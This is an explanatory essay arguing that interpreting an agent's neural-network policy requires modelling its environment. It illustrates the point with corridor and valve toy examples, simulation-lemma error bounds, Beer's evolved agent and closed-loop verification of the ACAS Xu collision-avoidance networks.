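# Why understanding an agent's policy depends on understanding its environment

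## What are a policy, an environment and mechanistic interpretability?

In machine learning, an agent is a system that repeatedly acts on its surroundings and receives new information after each action. Its policy is the rule that turns those observations, and sometimes a memory of earlier ones, into actions. Its environment is everything outside that rule, such as the walls of a maze or the websites that a software assistant visits. Most modern agents implement the policy as a neural network, a mathematical function with between a few dozen and many billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights, and the people who run it usually cannot tell how the agent will act by reading them.

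Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output) produce its outputs. Researchers in the field want to use that knowledge to predict and control what AI systems do. An agent's network contains its policy, but what the agent brings about also depends on its environment, which the network represents only partially, if at all. This raises the question of how much researchers can predict and control by understanding the network alone.

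### The loop of observation and action

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses an example with five cells in a column. The agent starts in one of the three middle cells, numbered 1 to 3 from the top, and moves up or down at each step. The run ends when it enters the top or bottom cell. Entering the bottom cell earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. Suppose the policy is a tiny network that takes the cell number as input and outputs the probabilities of moving up and down.

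The state is the full condition of the environment at one moment, here the agent's cell. The observation is the part of the state that reaches the policy, here the cell number, and the action is "up" or "down". The dynamics, or transition function, give the probability of each next state for the current state and action, written P(s′ | s, a). In this corridor, P(cell 3 | cell 2, down) = 1. Ice on the floor might lower that to 0.8 and leave the agent in cell 2 the rest of the time. The new state produces a new observation, the policy outputs a new action, and the cycle repeats until the end of the run, which is called a rollout. Control engineers call the environment the plant and the agent the controller.

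The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in cell 1 and always moves down collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0.81. A value function gives the expected return from each state under a particular policy. For the always-down policy, the values of cells 1, 2 and 3 are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. For a policy that tosses a fair coin at every step, the values are about 0.17, 0.38 and 0.67, because the agent often leaves at the top.

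So far the agent has had a perfect sensor. If the sensor reported only "middle" or "end", the three middle cells would look the same, which Murphy calls perceptual aliasing. This is partial observability, where the observation no longer determines the state. It doesn't matter in the original corridor, since "down" is right everywhere. But if the reward were in cell 2, the agent would need to go down from cell 1 and up from cell 3, and no policy can do that reliably if both cells look the same and it depends only on the current observation. Designers usually give the agent memory, either by feeding the network its last few observations or by using a recurrent network, whose internal state carries a summary of the past from step to step.

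### How training sets the weights

Reinforcement learning methods adjust the weights to increase the expected return. REINFORCE, one of the earliest, raises the probability of actions that led to high reward and lowers that of actions that led to little (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*). After a rollout, it changes the weights by η(G − b)∇log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to the action taken and G is the return. The gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes this action more likely, b is a baseline (commonly an estimate of the state's value), and η sets the size of the step.

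Suppose a single weight, passed through the standard S-shaped logistic function, sets the coin-tossing agent's probability of going down in cell 3. The agent goes down and earns 1. The baseline is 0.67, so the return is 0.33 better than expected. With η = 1, one update raises the probability of "down" from 50% to about 54%. After many such updates, the agent behaves almost like the always-down agent.

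The transition function does not appear in that formula, so the dynamics shape the weights only through the experience they produce. Model-based methods also train a world model, which predicts how the environment responds to actions and which the agent can use for planning. In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems from around the turn of 2022–23, Neel Nanda asks whether agents without a purpose-built world model develop something like one anyway, or whether they are just a large bundle of learned rules of thumb.

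A language model fits the same scheme once a program executes what it writes. By itself, the model turns a text into probabilities for the next token, a word or piece of a word. Zhang and colleagues point out that in ordinary fine-tuning on human preferences, the episode ends after one response, so the response can't influence any later state. An agent also writes strings that software outside the model executes, such as move("north") or a call to a search engine. A language model in the corridor might receive the sentence "You are in cell 2" and write move("down"). That string changes the agent's cell only because a program reads it and makes the move. Similarly, a web agent in WebShop, a simulated online shop used as an example in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), reads the instruction, the current page and the history so far, then writes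 an action such as click[buy now]. The environment sends back the next page and a reward.

### What the interpretability tools take in and give out

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define both behavioural and mechanistic interpretability in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as the study of a function from inputs to outputs. Behavioural interpretability looks only at pairs of inputs and outputs, while mechanistic interpretability examines the activations and weights in between. In the survey's stricter sense, mechanistic interpretability must also intervene on those activations and weights to establish causes as well as correlations. Neither definition includes what happens in the world after the output.

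A probe is a small model trained on labeled activations from one layer to predict the labels of new activations. For the corridor agent, a researcher could record the layer's activations when the agent is in each cell, label them "next to the reward" or "not next to the reward", and train the probe to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the information is present in that layer, though the network may not use it.

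Attribution takes an input and the network's output for it, and gives each part of the input a score. Many versions use the gradient, which measures how much the probability of "down" would change if an input number changed a little. Other versions score internal components or training examples, as *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) notes. The scores need careful interpretation. Barez and colleagues report that different methods can explain the same prediction quite differently, and that some are insensitive to the network's weights, which is a problem for methods meant to explain the network.

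Ablation disables a component of a network and measures how the output for a given input changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists three ways to do this: set the component's activation to zero, set it to its average over a dataset, or replace it with its value from a different input. The third is the usual form of activation patching. To demonstrate it, Cirillo and colleagues ran a sound-classifying network on the sounds of a vacuum cleaner and of rain, then repeated the rain run with one module's activation replaced by its activation from the vacuum cleaner run. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed. Patching any one of the first three such modules had the same effect on the answer.

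Patching needs two inputs that lead to different outputs. It would find nothing in the always-down agent, because every cell produces the same action. With the reward in cell 2 and a working sensor, a researcher could paste activations from cell 3 into a run from cell 1 and see which ones turn "down" into "up". In large networks, a separate run for each component takes a lot of compute. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect as ΔM ≈ ∂M/∂f · (f(x̃) − f(x)), which is the sensitivity of an output measure M to the activation f, times the difference in that activation between the two inputs. This covers every component with two forward runs and one backward pass. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that all such interventions test a component's role on a specified distribution of inputs. An agent's own actions help determine which inputs it meets.

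Steering changes a network's behaviour by adding a direction in activation space, multiplied by a strength, to its activations while it runs. The direction often comes from a probe.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons poor units of explanation. Sparse autoencoders address this problem. A sparse autoencoder expands an activation vector x into a longer vector h = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then reconstructs x as x̂ = W′h + b′. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total size of the entries in h, which pushes most of them to zero. The entries that remain are candidate features. Training uses no labels, so a researcher has to inspect the inputs that activate a feature, propose a meaning for it and test that meaning by intervention.

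Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, tried most of these tools on a real agent, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct choosing actions on live websites. They gave the model a list of the actions available on each page, but in 32.6% of 2,071 cases it wrote an action that was not on the list, often one aimed at a search box the page did not have. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, separated these cases from valid ones with a score of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering along the direction of a similar probe corrected up to 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones. Rescaling selected components corrected at most 8.9% of the invented actions, and most features from a ready-made sparse autoencoder had no evident connection to the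 error.

Then Aghzal and colleagues changed the action list from JSON, a data format, to numbered lines, and steering lost much of its effect. The direction they had found partly reflected the list's layout. Steering with it worked well in the original layout but did not explain why the model invents buttons. They tested one fairly small model and one kind of mistake, so the percentages may not carry over to other models or mistakes.

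### Computation, action and effect

A network's computation, the action that follows, and the effects of that action are easy to confuse. In cell 2 of the corridor, the network might compute a probability of 0.9 for "down". The agent samples from the probabilities and gets "down". The move takes it to cell 3 or, on ice, leaves it in cell 2. The tools above are for studying the computation, and they also cover the action when few steps separate it from the network's output. In a language agent, a sampling step and a program that parses the text come between the two. None of the tools takes the transition function as an input.

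In engineers' terms, an open-loop property is a statement about the network's output for given inputs, such as "in cell 2 the probability of 'down' is at least 0.9". A closed-loop property is a statement about the path that the policy and environment follow together over time, such as "the agent reaches the bottom within five steps". *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues) similarly separates surface-level failures, where the model gets one local output wrong, from trajectory-level failures, which develop over a run. Current methods are better suited to surface-level failures. Most techniques for finding circuits, the sub-networks behind a behaviour, explain the choice of a single token, according to Barez and colleagues, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to trace.

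### Three strengths of the claim

The idea that understanding a policy depends on understanding its environment can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

The mildest version, the outcome claim, says that the results of an agent's actions depend on the environment's dynamics as well as on the network's weights. If we reverse the corridor's controls, so that "down" moves the agent up, the same network that used to collect the reward every time now leaves by the top.

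The naming claim is that researchers can name a network's internal features only by reference to the environment. Suppose a hidden unit in the corridor network is active only in cell 3. "Next to the reward" is a natural name for it, but only to someone who knows what lies below cell 3. "Third cell" fits the same recordings just as well. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) cites a real case, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Probes for "black" and "white" squares gave very different results from probes for "my turn" and "your turn". The paper also argues that researchers can tell whether a language model has anything like beliefs only by observing its behavior across many contexts, because probes alone cannot distinguish believing something from merely acting as if it were true.

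The prediction claim, that nobody can predict what an agent will do without running it in its environment, is the boldest. It applies to agents whose every action changes what they observe next, over hundreds of steps, so that one early mistake in a forecast can make all the later predictions wrong. The corridor doesn't test this claim, because anyone can trace its rollouts by hand. The claim depends heavily on what counts as running the agent. A simulator is itself a model of the environment, so a researcher who forecasts by simulation has already accepted that the environment matters. The prediction claim would be refuted if someone correctly predicted the agent's later actions from only its weights and a written description of the world, without any rollout, but the outcome claim would still stand.

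## Why can the same weights lead to different outcomes?

Reversing the corridor's controls changes where the agent ends up without changing any of its weights. This happens because the probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and of the environment's responses, and the weights determine only the probabilities of the choices.

### The probability of a rollout

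Write a rollout as a sequence of states and actions: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in their draft textbook *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms*, give its probability as

Pr(rollout) = μ(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Here μ(s₀) is the probability of starting in state s₀. The weights determine every π factor, and a researcher can compute these by running the network on the relevant state. The environment determines μ and P. If the agent's sensor is imperfect, each step also includes the probability of the observation given the state, which the weights don't determine either.

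Suppose the corridor agent starts in cell 2 and its network gives "down" a probability of 0.9 in every cell. On a dry floor, the run that goes straight to the bottom has a probability of 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. On ice, where a move down works 80% of the time, the probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.52. With the controls reversed, the probability is zero because "down" never leads from cell 2 to cell 3.

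The weights are enough to answer some questions. For example, a researcher with a recording of that straight run can use them to work out which of two networks probably produced it, because the environment's factors are the same for both and cancel. The network above is 0.81/0.25 = 3.24 times as likely to have produced the run as a coin-tossing one, whether on ice or on a dry floor. But this comparison works only for a run that has already happened, so the researcher also needs P to predict which runs will happen.

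The same cancellation explains why the REINFORCE update contains no transition function. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms for μ and P have a gradient of zero because they don't depend on the weights. The dynamics still affect training through the rollouts, so a network trained in the reversed corridor will learn to go "up".

### A valve that lowers or raises the pressure

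A tank's pressure starts at 4 and rises by 1 at each step. A policy reads the gauge and opens a valve whenever the reading exceeds 5. If opening the valve removes 3 units, the pressure climbs to 6, the valve opens, and the next pressure is 6 + 1 − 3 = 4. The pressure then keeps cycling through 4, 5 and 6. If the valve is instead connected to a high-pressure supply, so that opening it adds 3 units, the same policy produces pressures of 4, 5, 6, 10, 14 and so on. Each reading above 5 makes the policy open the valve, which raises the pressure further.

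This network is about as easy to interpret as a network can be, since a single unit with a threshold at 5 could implement it. Its activations in the two tanks are identical for the first three readings. The open-loop property "the valve opens when the reading exceeds 5" holds in both tanks, but the closed-loop property "the pressure never exceeds 6" holds in only one. Naming the unit "pressure relief" would therefore be right for one tank and badly wrong for the other.

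The researcher doesn't need a full physical model of the tank to predict the outcome, though. Suppose opening the valve removes 3k units, where k = 1 for the normal valve and k = −1 for the reversed one.

| k | Effect of opening | Pressure over time | Highest pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | removes 3 | 4, 5, 6, 4, 5, 6, … | 6 |
| 1/2 | removes 1.5 | 4, 5, 6, 5.5, 5, 6, … | 6 |
| 1/3 | removes 1 | 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, … | 6 |
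| 0 | none | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, … | no limit |
| −1 | adds 3 | 4, 5, 6, 10, 14, … | no limit |

Whenever k is above 1/3, the pressure never exceeds 6. It starts at 4, so we only need to show that if it is at most 6 at one step, it is at most 6 at the next. If the pressure is 5 or less, the valve stays shut and the pressure rises by 1, to at most 6. If it is above 5 but no more than 6, the valve opens and lets out more than the 1 unit that flows in, so the pressure falls. A similar proof for an aircraft controller has to cover far more states, but here the researcher only needs to know that the open valve lets out more than comes in.

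The proof also assumes that the gauge is accurate and the valve releases gas without delay. If the gauge reads 2 units too low, the valve opens only when the pressure is above 7, and the pressure eventually cycles through 6, 7 and 8. If the gauge is accurate but the gas leaves one step late, the pressure reaches 7 before it falls. In both cases the valve still removes 3 units.

### From single steps to expected return

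Often the question is about a total, such as the expected return, and not about one path. Assume a finite number of states and a policy that depends only on the current one. Averaging over the policy's actions gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and the expected reward in each state:

P_π(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)  and  r_π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) r(s, a).

The value of a state is the expected reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands, so V = r_π + γP_πV. Moving the V terms to one side gives (I − γP_π)V = r_π, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

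V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r_π.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the inverse exists whenever γ is below 1. Each entry of P_πx is an average of the entries of x, so if x isn't zero, the largest absolute value in γP_πx is smaller than the largest in x. This means x − γP_πx is zero only when x is zero.

For the always-down agent in the dry corridor, the formula gives values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, as before. On ice they fall to about 0.75, 0.86 and 0.98, and with the controls reversed all three are zero. The weights affect the formula only through P_π and r_π, which also depend on the environment. Opposite policies can also have identical values, because an always-up agent in the reversed corridor has the same P_π and r_π as an always-down agent in the normal one.

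### How far a slightly wrong model can mislead

In practice, a forecaster's model of the environment is never quite right. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration, bounds the resulting error in the predicted value.

Suppose the forecaster has the policy and the rewards exactly right but uses dynamics P̂ in place of the real dynamics P. The L1 error in a state is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and modelled probabilities of each next state, and ε is the largest L1 error in any state. An L1 error of 0.01 means that the model puts half a percent of the probability on the wrong next states.

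The real values satisfy V = r_π + γP_πV, and the predicted ones satisfy V̂ = r_π + γP̂_πV̂. Subtracting the two and rearranging gives

V − V̂ = γ(P_π − P̂_π)V + γP̂_π(V − V̂).

Let D be the largest gap between V and V̂ in any state. The term γP̂_π(V − V̂) is a discounted average of such gaps, so it is at most γD. The remaining term is the new error from a single step. With rewards from 0 to 1, values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so moving ε/2 of the probability can change the expected next value by at most ε/(2(1 − γ)). That gives D ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)) + γD, and hence

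D ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.0099/0.0002 = 49.5. The largest possible value is 100, so a model that is off by half a percent at each step could mispredict the return by almost half the maximum. Agarwal and colleagues use a slightly cruder step that drops the factor of ½, which gives a bound of 99, almost the maximum possible error. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps here. Errors in the rewards matter much less. If the forecaster also misjudged every reward by 0.01, that would add at most 1 to the error.

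The worst-case figure of 49.5 is too pessimistic. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the usual derivation overcounts. It adds another half percent of misplaced probability at every step, so the total reaches 100% at step 200 and then keeps rising, even though probability can't exceed 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the real and predicted distributions over states. At least 99.5% of the overlap survives each step, so at least 0.995ᵗ remains after t steps, or about 37% at step 200. With the same numbers, their bound is about 33.1.

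Lobel and Parr's bound cannot be tightened in general, because they construct a case that reaches it. Suppose a machine earns 1 at every step and never breaks, but the forecaster's model gives it a 0.5% chance of breaking at each step, after which it earns nothing forever. The real value is 100 and the predicted value is about 66.9. If a broken machine instead always starts working again after one step, both in the model and in reality, the model's error about breakdowns is unchanged, but the predicted value is about 99.5, only half a unit off. So a small error in the dynamics does the most harm when it concerns something irreversible.

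A forecast's accuracy also depends on its length. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that the real and modelled distributions over states differ after H steps by at most H times the one-step error, measured as the share of probability in the wrong place. If the one-step error is 0.5%, the distributions differ by at most 5% after ten steps, but after 200 steps the bound allows them to be completely different. The paper also considers a forecaster who only has to pick the best of several options. The forecaster will pick correctly if the best option beats the next by more than twice the largest error in the predicted values, so a model can get every value somewhat wrong and still lead to the right choice.

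*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits the error at each step into two parts. Response error is the simulator's mistake about what happens in the states the agent actually reaches. State-displacement error arises because the simulator puts the agent in the wrong states. If a forecaster simulates the reversed tank with a normal valve, the simulated pressure is 4 when the real one is 10, so even a perfect formula for the damage at each pressure would give the wrong result.

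A model's errors also don't matter if they concern states that never come up. If a valve keeps the pressure in a tank from exceeding 6, for example, the model can be wrong about how the tank behaves at 50. This is relevant to models fitted to data, because the data come from a particular policy. The 2022 survey gives a second version of the lemma for this case, in which the error depends on the model's bias and on how far the policy under study differs from the one that collected the data. A simulator can therefore be reliable for a cautious agent but unreliable for a reckless one.

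All these bounds assume perfect knowledge of the policy, so they describe the uncertainty that would remain even if mechanistic interpretability fully succeeded. Real explanations of networks also contain mistakes, and how much those matter depends on the environment. In Agarwal and colleagues' performance difference lemma, the gap in value between two policies depends on how often the agent visits each state and how much better or worse one policy's actions are there. Suppose the valve network shuts the valve at readings above 20, but its explanation misses this. With a normal valve, the pressure never gets that high, so the explanation predicts every action correctly. With the reversed valve, the readings run 4, 5, 6, 10, 14, 18, 22, and the explanation predicts the wrong action at the seventh reading.

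### Simon's ant

The idea is older than modern neural networks. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon describes an ant walking home across a beach. It angles up a steep slope and goes around a pebble, leaving a jagged path that would be hard to describe geometrically. Simon argues that the path's complexity "is really a complexity in the surface of the beach". The ant has a general sense of where home is and deals with obstacles as it reaches them. Another small creature with the same home might well take a very similar path.

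Simon imagines building an ant-sized machine with a few such rules, for example to climb steep slopes at an angle and to detour around anything impassable. He treats how much its behaviour would differ from the ant's as an empirical question. If simple rules reproduce the ant's path on this beach and on similar ones, then the ant is simple as a behaving system, however complicated its cells are. Nobody could draw the path from a map of the ant's cells without having seen the beach, though knowing the beach and a few rules might be enough to come close.

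Simon then makes the same claim about people, with two reservations. He limits it to thinking, not the rest of the body, and he counts a person's stored memories as part of the environment. The second is a large concession. A large language model has absorbed a vast amount of text into its weights, and Simon's definition would count much of that as part of the environment. Under the more usual definition, where the policy includes everything in the network, such an agent is not simple. Simon's argument does show that complicated behaviour is weak evidence of a complicated policy, but it does not show that the inside of a modern agent is unimportant.

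### Beer's circle-catching agent

Randall Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) analyses a simulated agent at every level, which is possible because the agent is so small. The agent slides left and right while objects fall towards it, and it senses them with seven rays that measure distance. Its network has 14 neurons: seven for the sensors, five in between and two for the motors. Beer used an evolutionary algorithm to set the network's parameters so that the agent would catch circles and avoid diamonds. The best agent scored about 97% on 10,000 random trials.

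The agent first moves to centre the object in its view, then scans back and forth beneath it, and finally either settles under it or moves away. Beer found no neuron that detects circles and none that detects corners. The agent responds mainly to the object's width, but he found no combination of the middle neurons that represented width. The same neurons are active at several points in both circle and diamond trials.

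Holding the object still gave further evidence against the guess. At a vertical distance of 75 units, the agent centred a circle and avoided a diamond, as expected. At 50 units, it avoided the circle and centred the diamond. This reversal never causes errors in normal trials, because the agent has already centred the circle or moved away from the diamond by the time the object is that close. A researcher who tested the network only on stationary objects at close range would conclude that it catches diamonds.

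To explain the behaviour, Beer had to treat the nervous system, body and environment as a single dynamical system, a set of variables with equations for how they change over time. The system has 16 equations, one for each neuron and two for the object's position relative to the agent. The object's position determines the sensor inputs, the neurons drive the motors, and the agent's movement changes the object's relative position.

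The scanning comes from this loop. Beer calculated, for every position of the object, the speed at which the agent would eventually move if the object stayed there. That map depends only on the network and the geometry of the sensors, so it is an open-loop property. But the object keeps moving and the neurons take time to respond, so the agent never quite reaches the speed on the map. It overshoots the object, turns back and overshoots again. When Beer made the middle neurons respond faster, the agent became much worse at telling the shapes apart. For a diamond, which is wider, the regions of the map where the agent moves away from the object are larger and begin further up, so the agent enters them in mid-scan and moves off to the side.

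Beer also explained a strange mistake by analyzing the combined system. He tested shapes between a circle (0) and a diamond (1). The agent switched from catching to avoiding at about 0.3, as expected, but started catching again at about 0.85. The plotted paths of the whole system formed two bundles that wound around each other, one for objects that started on the left and one for objects that started on the right. The agent caught an object when the bundles collided at the midline instead of crossing. For circles, they collided after three crossings. As objects got wider, the bundles unwound, and at about 0.85 they collided where the third crossing had been.

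Two crossings were left, so Beer predicted two more ranges of width, both wider than the normal diamond, at which the agent would catch objects it should avoid. He found both, close to the widths he had calculated. He hadn't yet run the agent at those widths, so this is some evidence against the strongest claim, that nobody can predict an agent's behaviour without running it. But he made the predictions by studying many rollouts with narrower objects, and he had the exact equations of the environment.

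The loop also made it hard to say when the agent decides. Beer swapped a circle for a diamond, or the reverse, at different moments during the fall. The agent's commitment to catching or avoiding it came and went, and became stable only when the movement was nearly complete. In his view, the distinction between the shapes emerges only as the agent and the object interact, and isn't present in the network by itself.

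Studying the individual neurons was still useful. From the wiring and the activity during trials, Beer worked out that one middle neuron ends the last scan beneath a circle by inhibiting another. He predicted that briefly cutting this connection just as the object neared the midline would make the agent avoid circles, and the agent did. He could predict this behaviour because he already knew where the object would be at that moment. This is the kind of causal test mechanistic interpretability aims for. Removing a different neuron barely affected how well the agent avoided diamonds but lowered its score on circles from 95% to 89%, because that neuron has a small but crucial effect at one point in the behaviour.

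In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on the paper, the philosopher Andy Clark calls it a tour de force and notes that behaviour of this kind looks, on the surface, well suited to the traditional approach of breaking a problem into parts. Beer doesn't reject that approach entirely. He argues that explaining the combined behaviour requires separating agent from environment and studying how each affects the other. It is uncertain how far his findings apply to other agents, since he analysed only one, and even with 14 neurons he could not picture the system's 16 dimensions at once. The analysis was feasible because falling objects take the agent through only a tiny fraction of its possible states.

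## Can a controller's network pass its checks and still allow a collision?

Beer could explain his agent because it had only 14 neurons and he knew the exact equations of its world. Engineers who build flight controllers face the same problem with bigger networks, and their mistakes can kill people. The most studied case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Once a second, it takes measurements of a nearby aircraft (the intruder) and advises the drone (the ownship) to turn or carry on. One group of researchers proved that an early neural-network version gives suitable advice in several kinds of encounter. Another group later found encounters in which the drone collides with the intruder even though it follows the advice exactly.

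### From a table to 45 networks

The policy began as a table, as Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018). Its designers modelled encounters as states, actions and transition probabilities, then used dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each action from the values of the states it can lead to. A state has seven variables: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

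The table holds five scores for each of 120 million states, or 600 million numbers. These take up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers, so Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the scores. Training with the usual squared-error penalty gave accurate scores but often changed which advisory had the best score, because the top two scores tend to be close. They therefore increased the penalty for scoring the best advisory too low or any other too high. The network kept 72–74% of the table's turn advisories with the usual penalty and 90–94% with the new one.

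This single network needed 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long to run as the table. Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. They then simulated 10 million encounters with noisy sensors. There were about 1,450 near-collisions with the networks and about 1,470 with the table, so the compression had not reduced average safety. Julian and colleagues also pointed out that simulations can't guarantee correct behaviour in every possible state.

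### What the network-level proofs covered

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to give such guarantees for the networks' outputs. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which either pass their input on or output zero. Once we fix which units are on, the network is linear and standard methods can analyse it, but there are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns. The Reluplex algorithm searches for an input that violates a given property. It lets some units break the ReLU rule temporarily, corrects them one at a time, and considers the on and off cases separately only for units that need repeated correction. If it shows that no violating input exists, the property holds for every input in the region, including those between the points a simulation would sample.

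One of the ten properties requires that the network never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove this for all 42 networks they tested it on, in about eight hours of computing. Other properties did not hold. In one network, for example, Reluplex found an input with a large vertical separation for which the advisory disagreed with the table.

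These are open-loop properties. A proof that covers every input in a region is stronger than most evidence from mechanistic interpretability, since probes and interventions test only a sample of inputs. But the proof covers only the network's advisory for each input, not how far the aircraft moves in the next second or what the network will advise then.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, added the aircraft. Their equations for the ownship are

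x′ = v cos θ,  y′ = v sin θ,  θ′ = u,

where x and y give its position, v is its speed, θ is its heading, and a prime means a rate of change. The turn rate u is 0, ±1.5 or ±3 degrees per second, depending on the advisory. The intruder follows the same equations with u = 0.

Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the system. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. The sensors are perfect, so the analysis needs no model of a radar or camera. The ownship carries out every advisory exactly and at once. If the system fails under these conditions, sensor noise and slow pilots can't be the cause.

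They counted a state as unsafe if the aircraft were at the same altitude and less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart horizontally, which aviation calls a near mid-air collision. Only relative positions matter, so they placed the intruder at the origin, flying east. They divided the unsafe states into cells 500 feet wide, with speeds in steps of 100 feet per second and headings in steps of 1.5 degrees. This gave 4 cells for position, 11 for the ownship's speed, 12 for the intruder's speed and 240 for heading. Multiplying these together, then by the five possible previous advisories and by two for whether the aircraft start at the same altitude or converge vertically, gives 1,267,200 cells.

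For each cell, the method works out where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. The turn rate is constant during that second, which makes the equations linear in the positions and velocities, so multiplying by a single matrix gives the exact set of earlier states. The method then has to find which of those states would have made the network give the advisory that leads to the collision. It can't check an infinite number of states individually, so Bak and Tran altered the system slightly by rounding the state to a grid before it reaches the network. This left a finite number of rounded states, and they ran the network on each. They discarded every state where it gave a different advisory and repeated the search from the rest.

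The search ends in one of two ways. If no earlier states remain, nothing can lead to that collision. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, they are outside the system's range, and the search has found a path from a legitimate starting point to a collision. Rounding might have created that path, so Bak and Tran then ran the original system, without rounding, from the same starting point. If the aircraft didn't collide, they made the grid finer and searched again.

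This procedure doesn't require understanding the network's weights, because Bak and Tran only ran the network on chosen inputs. They added the aircraft equations and the repetition over time to the earlier proofs.

### The collisions

The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision in the original system. Bak and Tran describe four cases in detail:

| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Duration | What happened |
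|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 58 s | The ownship turned as soon as the intruder came into range, but failed to get clear |
| 114 | 1,100 | 61 s | The ownship turned into the path of an intruder that would have missed it |
| 964 | 1,198 | 75 s | The ownship kept turning right in the last few seconds, which probably caused the collision |
| 111 | 390 | 159 s | The advisory switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

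The second case is the most worrying. The intruder starts 61,462 feet away, behind the ownship and to its left, on a course that will cross behind it. If the ownship flew straight on, the intruder would pass about 4,300 feet away. The system advises "clear of conflict" for seven seconds. When the aircraft are 54,540 feet apart, it switches to a weak right turn, and it then advises a right turn every second for 54 seconds. These turns take the ownship back across the intruder's path, and the two aircraft end up 254 feet apart. The system can therefore cause some collisions even if it reduces the total number.

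Most of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried limiting the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, they checked 3.7 million cells in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. This proves safety only for the system with rounding, not for the original networks. An aircraft could use the version with rounding, though it would perform somewhat worse. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second, and an intruder closing at more than 1,000 feet per second could cross the whole danger zone between two checks. When Bak and Tran lowered the ownship's speed range to 950–1,000 feet per second, they found the third collision in the table.

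Random simulation would have missed much of what the backward search found. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters at equal altitude under the same ideal assumptions, and about 17 in every 1.5 million ended in a collision. The ownship flew no faster than 452 feet per second in any of those collisions, whereas the backward search had found a collision with the ownship flying at 882.

The collisions are strong evidence for the outcome claim. The proof for fast aircraft is some evidence against the claim that nobody can predict an agent's behaviour without running it, because the proof covers every encounter in its speed range without a separate rollout for each. However, the backward search is a kind of simulation in reverse.

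### Why forward analysis loses precision

Most closed-loop methods work forwards from a set of possible initial states. They compute a set that contains every state the system could reach one step later, then repeat the calculation from that new set. This is called reachability analysis. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe. The sets are usually somewhat too large, because exact ones are too complicated to compute, so finding an unsafe state in one does not show whether the system is safe.

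*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) applies this to ACAS Xu. It represents states as boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable. For each box, one tool computes bounds that contain all the aircraft's possible movements during the next second, including the moments between decisions, and another finds every advisory the network might give for a state in the box. If two advisories are possible, the analysis has to follow both.

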